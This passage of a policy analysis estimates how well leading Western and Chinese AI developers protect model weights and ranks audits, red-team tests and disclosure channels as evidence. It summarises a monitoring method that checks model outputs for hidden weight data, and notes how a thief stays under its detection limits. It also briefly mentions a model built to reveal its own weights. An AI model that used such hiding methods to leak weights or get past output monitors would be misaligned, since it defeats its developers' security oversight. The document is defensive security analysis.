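Some people would say the comparison doesn't matter, because no developer could stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) plans for such an attacker and names a lab close to automating AI research as a primary example of who needs protection. It argues that a model's value at that stage comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company, so a rival state would want it badly. The odds above also imply an 85 percent chance that even the best Western developer is below SL4, in which case a state might succeed with one of its many routine operations, without making the theft a priority.

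This argument works well for the few models that a state wants most, but poorly for others. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Sella Nevo says a national AI project would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China. Lower levels still stop gangs, disgruntled employees and weaker states.

How much the gap matters depends on how often the strongest attackers try. Suppose gangs attack each of two developers three times a year, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success against the stronger developer and a 50 percent chance against the weaker one. Suppose also that a top-priority state operation always succeeds. If each developer has a 10 percent chance of facing one in a given year, the stronger developer has a 23 percent chance of losing its weights that year and the weaker one an 89 percent chance. If the chance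 of a state operation is 90 percent, those figures rise to 91 and 99 percent, so the gap hardly matters.

The gap also affects how many thieves end up with a model. A state that steals weights has reasons to keep them to itself, while a criminal might sell or publish them. If two developers have models of similar ability, the state can take the one that is easier to steal. In that case, the stronger developer's extra security doesn't keep the state from getting a model of that ability.

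### Western and Chinese developers

Security levels vary almost as much among the Western developers as between them and the Chinese ones. By the averages in the table, Google DeepMind is 0.95 levels above Mistral, 0.98 above the average of the four Chinese developers and 1.25 above DeepSeek. The average Western developer is only about 0.4 levels above the average Chinese one. DeepSeek's average is lower than the other Chinese developers' almost entirely because of one exposed database. If DeepSeek had Moonshot's odds, the widest gap between a Western and a Chinese developer would be 1.05 levels, 0.1 more than the widest gap among the Western developers.

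Comparing developers in pairs shows how much the groups overlap. If the errors in the estimates are independent, Anthropic has a 58 percent chance of being at a higher security level than xAI. The chance is 60 percent for Mistral and for Z.ai, 65 percent for Moonshot and 75 percent for DeepSeek. It is only 45 percent for Alibaba, because Anthropic and Alibaba are quite likely to be at the same level. Knowing that a developer is a start-up that gives its main models away is more informative about its security than knowing only that it is Chinese.

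The Future of Life Institute's safety scores follow a similar pattern. Western companies ranked first and last, and the three Chinese companies all scored between Meta and Mistral.

A gap of one level still matters less at Moonshot than at xAI, because Moonshot would usually release a stolen model publicly a few weeks later anyway. Moonshot told CBS News that its most powerful open model still trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it beat some closed models at rebuilding software from scratch. Getting a model a few weeks early becomes more valuable to a thief as such models get closer to the frontier.

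The estimated gap between Western and Chinese developers is also less certain than the gaps among Western ones. The same experts have rated several of the American developers on the same scale, so many of their errors cancel when one rating is subtracted from another. The Chinese estimates rest on other evidence, such as an open database, a survey answer and what is normal for a start-up, so fewer errors cancel, and a gap of zero or two levels is more plausible.

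## Which new evidence would narrow the estimate most

The estimated gap between the best- and worst-protected Western developers is 1.1 levels. If the errors in the two developers' estimates are independent, the gap has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 0.85, which means a typical error of about 0.9 of a level. Uncertainty about the worst developer's level contributes 0.46 of the variance, and uncertainty about the best developer's contributes 0.39. Learning the worst developer's exact level would still leave a typical error of about 0.6 of a level, and learning the best developer's would leave about 0.7.

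### How to rank an observation

An observation is useful when its likelihood ratio between neighbouring security levels is far from 1. If a weaker company can easily produce the same evidence, the ratio moves towards 1 and the observation is less useful. Outsiders cannot use it while the company keeps it secret, so the last step is to multiply its value by the chance that it becomes public.

Suppose a full audit would reveal a developer's exact level. Companies with bad results have a strong reason to hide them, so assume for illustration that an audit of the best developer has a 50 percent chance of being published and an audit of the worst has a 5 percent chance. The expected reduction in variance is then 0.195 for the best developer (0.5 × 0.39) and 0.023 for the worst (0.05 × 0.46). The reduction for the worst is about an eighth as large, even though its audit would reduce variance more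 if published. A rule that raised the worst developer's chance of publication from 5 to 55 percent would add 0.23 to the expected reduction, more than the total from auditing the best.

Auditing one leading developer would reduce the uncertainty by less than the 0.39 given for the best developer, because outsiders don't know whether Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI is best protected. No published plan for outside evaluators focuses mainly on weight security. If the chance that an audit is published is 10 percent, the expected reduction falls to 0.039.

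Most evidence would only partly reveal a developer's security level. Suppose a developer hires a team to try to copy its weights with $1 million, the budget of RAND's OC3 attacker, and that such a team fails against 25 percent of developers at SL2, 85 percent at SL3 and 95 percent at SL4. Before the test, the best Western developer has a 25 percent chance of being at SL2, 60 percent at SL3 and 15 percent at SL4, so the team has about a 72 percent chance of failing. If it fails, the chances of SL2, SL3 and SL4 become about 9, 71 and 20 percent, with a variance of 0.27. If it succeeds, they become about 66, 32 and 3 percent, with a variance of 0.29. On average, the variance falls from 0.39 to 0.28, so one honestly published test removes less than a third of the uncertainty about that developer.

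### Six candidates

The table applies the same calculation to six observations about the best Western developer. All the percentages are illustrative.

| Observation | Chance of it at SL2, SL3, SL4 | Reduction if published | Chance of publication | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100 people can read the weights | 30, 75, 90% | 0.07 | 30% | 0.021 |
| An outside team with $1 million fails to get the weights | 25, 85, 95% | 0.11 | 15% | 0.017 |
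| An outsider measures that copying the weights out would take over two months | 10, 50, 95% | 0.11 | 15% | 0.016 |
| The company has at least 100 security staff | 50, 70, 85% | 0.02 | 70% | 0.015 |
| The company notices a staged intrusion within a week | 40, 70, 90% | 0.04 | 20% | 0.009 |
| The company holds a general security certificate | 90, 95, 97% | under 0.01 | 95% | 0.004 |

The expected reductions add up to about 0.08 of the 0.85, which probably overstates their combined effect because the observations overlap. The top four are too close to rank firmly, since a small change in the chance of publication would reorder them. If publication were certain, the red-team test and the data measurement would be clearly ahead.

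The number of people who can read the weights comes first because a company can publish it without helping a thief much. It would also test Dean's assumption that about 1,000 employees at each leading American developer worked directly with the weights. But a company might define "read" narrowly and report 40 people, leaving out administrators who could give themselves access, engineers who can run any code on the servers, and staff at a cloud partner. A useful figure would count each of these groups separately. Lying outright would be risky, because hundreds of employees know whether they have access, and some of them will leave and could contradict the company.

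A red-team test is harder to fake, but a company can choose which tests to publish. Under the assumptions above, an SL2 developer that commissions four independent tests has a 68 percent chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.75^4). If it publishes only a passing result, the likelihood ratio between SL3 and SL2 falls from 3.4 to about 1.5. The company should therefore announce each test before it starts, along with the budget, the time allowed and whether the testers begin with an employee's access. Even then, testers who obey the law won't blackmail an engineer or threaten a family, so the result is weaker evidence about the insider part of SL3 than about the hacking part.

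The test's budget should also match what outsiders are unsure about. For the worst-protected developer, they are mainly unsure whether it is at SL1 or SL2. If a team with $10,000 fails against 25 percent of developers at SL1, 85 percent at SL2 and 95 percent at SL3, one test reduces the variance by about 0.15. A $1 million test of the same developer reduces it by about 0.14.

The time a company takes to notice an intrusion is a good measure of its monitoring, but figures from real intrusions are biased because they leave out the ones it never noticed. A company that notices half of its intrusions within two days and never notices the rest will truthfully report a delay of at most two days. Staged intrusions avoid this bias because the testers know about every attempt.

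Outsiders can estimate security headcount from job advertisements and professional profiles. These estimates add little about the three leading developers, which probably all have dozens of security staff, but they would be more useful for Mistral or xAI, where a team of ten would fall well short of the two dozen that RAND asks for at SL3. However, a company could easily inflate the figure by changing job titles.

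A general certificate is worth very little unless its scope statement covers the training cluster.

### Outgoing data and the check on a model's answers

A limit on outgoing data works best where little data needs to leave. Servers that answer customers must often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, and a thief who controls one can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit how much hidden data such answers can carry.

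A language model chooses each token at random according to probabilities it calculates, and the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. A second, trusted machine with the same model, prompt and seed will nearly always choose the same tokens, though small differences between chips change a few. To hide data in an answer, a thief has to choose different tokens. The trusted machine flags choices that the seed and ordinary hardware differences would be unlikely to produce, so the thief can hide data only in the small variation that honest servers also show. Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the second machine can process the finished answer in one pass instead of producing it a token at a time.

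With the check running on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic for hidden data. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks that take days or weeks, and leaks so slow that the model may be out of date by the end. A thief who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the file from each belongs in the first group. The check is meant to force such a thief to trigger an alarm or slow down.

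The result is less reassuring in light of RAND's advice on compressed models. If the valuable part of the model is a tenth of the file, an attacker taking 5 gigabytes a day would have it in 20 days, well within the two months in Dean's definition. That rate is about 1,825 gigabytes a year, roughly 36 times the ceiling RAND suggested for SL4. A developer would need to combine this check with other controls, such as smaller caps on each server.

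False alarms are a practical problem. The paper gives their rate as under 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. If the rate applies to whole answers, a service with 10 million answers a day would have to sort out up to 100,000 false alarms a day at the first rate, or about 1,000 at the second. The method also assumes that the thief doesn't control the checking machine, and it doesn't cover a model whose intended behaviour is to reveal its own weights. An engineer who copies the weights from a research cluster wouldn't go through the check.

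One of the paper's five authors works at Anthropic, but that doesn't show that Anthropic uses the method. A developer using it could publish its daily traffic, the share of that traffic that could hide data, and the share of its servers that the check covers. Anyone could then work out how long it would take to steal the weights through customer answers, and an outside engineer could confirm the figures without seeing the weights. Publishing them would probably give away little, since the code is already public.

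### Who could bring the evidence out

Several public bodies and outside groups were seeking information from developers in late 2026, but none focused mainly on the security of model weights.

| Channel | Whom it reaches | Position in early December 2026 | What it could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI | METR inside Anthropic since October, four groups signed with OpenAI in November | what an ordinary staff account can reach |
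| White House accord | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia | external auditors due by 31 December 2026 | an outside opinion, if it covers weights |
| Ro Khanna's letters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | sent 30 September | attempted thefts and defences against them |
| European Commission requests | companies that offer models in the EU | sent in August | security goals, including Mistral's |
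| Illinois audits | large developers under state law | annual from 2028 | a dated result every year |
| California's scheme for auditors | audit firms | signed into law in autumn 2026 | a check on who does the auditing |

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. METR could report whether its staff accounts could open a weights file without running any tests. That would be better evidence about protection against insiders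 than Anthropic's own list of controls.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company saying the first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". He welcomed the choice of Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, saying none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

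The accord covers the most developers and has the nearest deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards a month later, by 31 January 2027. The controls they promised concern dangerous abilities and models that break into other systems. A careful auditor might also check how well weights are protected, but Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the text doesn't set technical standards for what an auditor must test, name any auditors, or include penalties.

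Khanna's letters are more relevant. Alper reported for Reuters that Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the five companies for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and what they do to prevent it. The number of attempts would need careful interpretation, because a leading developer with good monitoring should have seen some, and a report of none would suggest that the company isn't looking for them.

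A member of the minority party can't compel an answer alone, and such requests have had mixed results. In August, Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. According to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), both companies sent some information, but neither met the standard he had asked for. Khanna had earlier written to Chinese developers too, and they have even less reason to reply.

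The AI Act lets the European Commission fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. Of the existing channels, these requests are the most likely to produce information about Mistral, whose odds stand in for those of the worst-protected Western developer. But the Commission has to protect trade secrets, so the answers may never reach outsiders. It could still help by publishing only which classes of attacker each company says it can stop.

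The American states are moving more slowly. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions Illinois's safety audits and California's new process for validating AI auditors, and describes a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that includes independent evaluation. Officials have yet to write or apply the rules that will determine whether any of these would examine weights. An annual audit would at least show change over time, which none of the published estimates can do.

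Regular publication of audits would provide evidence even about companies that refuse to take part. A developer's silence is weak evidence as long as hardly anyone publishes audits. Suppose publishing becomes customary, and 20 percent of developers at SL1, 50 percent at SL2 and 80 percent at SL3 publish an audit. If a developer with Mistral's probabilities of 35, 50 and 15 percent for the three levels published nothing, those probabilities would shift to about 50, 45 and 5 percent.

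### Four ways to check compliance

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways to improve developers' security, drawing on existing American rules for industries such as nuclear power, health care and payment cards. They rated government-enforced standards highest for both security and compliance. Under these standards, inspectors would visit, companies would report incidents, whistleblowers would be protected and the government would run simulated attacks. Outside assessors would do the audits under both a scheme for companies that sell to the federal government and certification by the industry itself, and the industry's results would go into a public register. With self-regulation, companies would choose their own practices and cooperate with the government voluntarily.

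Their ranking is based on protection, and ranking by what outsiders would learn could give a different order. Government attacks on a developer's systems would be the best test of outcomes in any of the four, but officials would probably keep the results secret. A public register would show who had passed, though Mitch and colleagues expected an industry scheme to set weaker standards so that companies would join. The register might therefore help distinguish SL1 from SL2 but not SL3 from SL4. Both schemes would publicly name companies that fail to comply, and such a notice would be strong evidence because no company would want to fake it.

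The accord resembles the fourth approach with an auditor added. RAND rated that approach low on security because only willing companies take part and practices stay uneven. For the same reasons, outsiders would learn least from it about the worst-protected developer.

### What an audit could hide

An accurate audit can still omit the systems a thief would target. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. An audit of weight security, for example, might cover a developer's own data centres but omit the copies held by cloud partners. Desai also asks whether the firm that audits the controls helped to design them. She runs a company that sells such assessments, so she gains from stricter rules about who may do them, but this doesn't undermine her point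 about scope.

Even within an audit's scope, auditors look at only a sample. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier lab, where reading the internal documents alone would take most of their time. Sampling is a problem because the least protected copy of a model determines its security level. If weights sit on 40 systems, one of them badly protected, auditors who inspect 10 at random have a 75 percent chance of missing it. With three badly protected systems, the chance of missing them all is still 41 percent.

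Redactions can remove the useful part of a finding. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. A refusal to confirm who can read the weights would also be evidence.

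The company being audited also chooses the auditor, so an evaluator who hopes for another contract may soften a bad finding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

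Finally, auditing a developer's security adds a little risk, because an evaluator with a company laptop and employee-like access gives thieves another set of accounts to attack. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though that key gave no access to a developer's secrets. Auditors who check only logs, settings and test results would add less risk than auditors who can use unreleased models.

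### What would show a Chinese developer to be stronger than assumed

Evidence of good security at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai will be harder to recognise than evidence of bad security. If another firm searched DeepSeek's systems as thoroughly as Wiz did and found nothing, DeepSeek's chance of being at SL1 would fall only from 55 to about 51 percent, using the earlier chances for a mistake like the open database. Several clean searches over a few years would lower it further, provided that firms publish them as readily as they would publish a discovery.

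A developer could provide much better evidence by offering a prize. It could put a dummy file on the servers that hold its unreleased model, protect it in the same way, and offer $10,000 to anyone who copies it. The file would be worthless, so the company would reveal nothing, and outsiders could see whether anyone claimed the money. If the prize works like the $10,000 test described earlier and nobody claims it, DeepSeek's odds would move from 55, 40 and 5 percent to about 26, 65 and 9, and its average level from 1.5 to 1.8, the same as Mistral's. A $1 million prize would test for SL3. The prize would have to stay open to foreigners, and the company would have to promise not to sue or report participants. Chinese rules on hacking and on exporting data might not allow this.

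A company's published working methods could also be evidence of good security. For example, if Moonshot researchers described in a technical paper how they train and test models without direct access to the weights, the account would be hard to fake, because other engineers could judge whether the method works and former colleagues could contradict it.

How long a company keeps a strong model private also matters. If Alibaba held back its best Qwen model for a year and no copy appeared, that would be weak evidence of good protection, but stronger than the absence of leaks at a company that publishes everything within weeks. A state that stole the model would keep the copy to itself, so this evidence applies only to protection against criminals and staff who might leak the file.

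American officials may hold the best evidence. Proof that an American intelligence service tried and failed to steal a Chinese developer's files would do the most to raise the estimate of that developer's security above SL3, but this kind of evidence is the least likely to become public.
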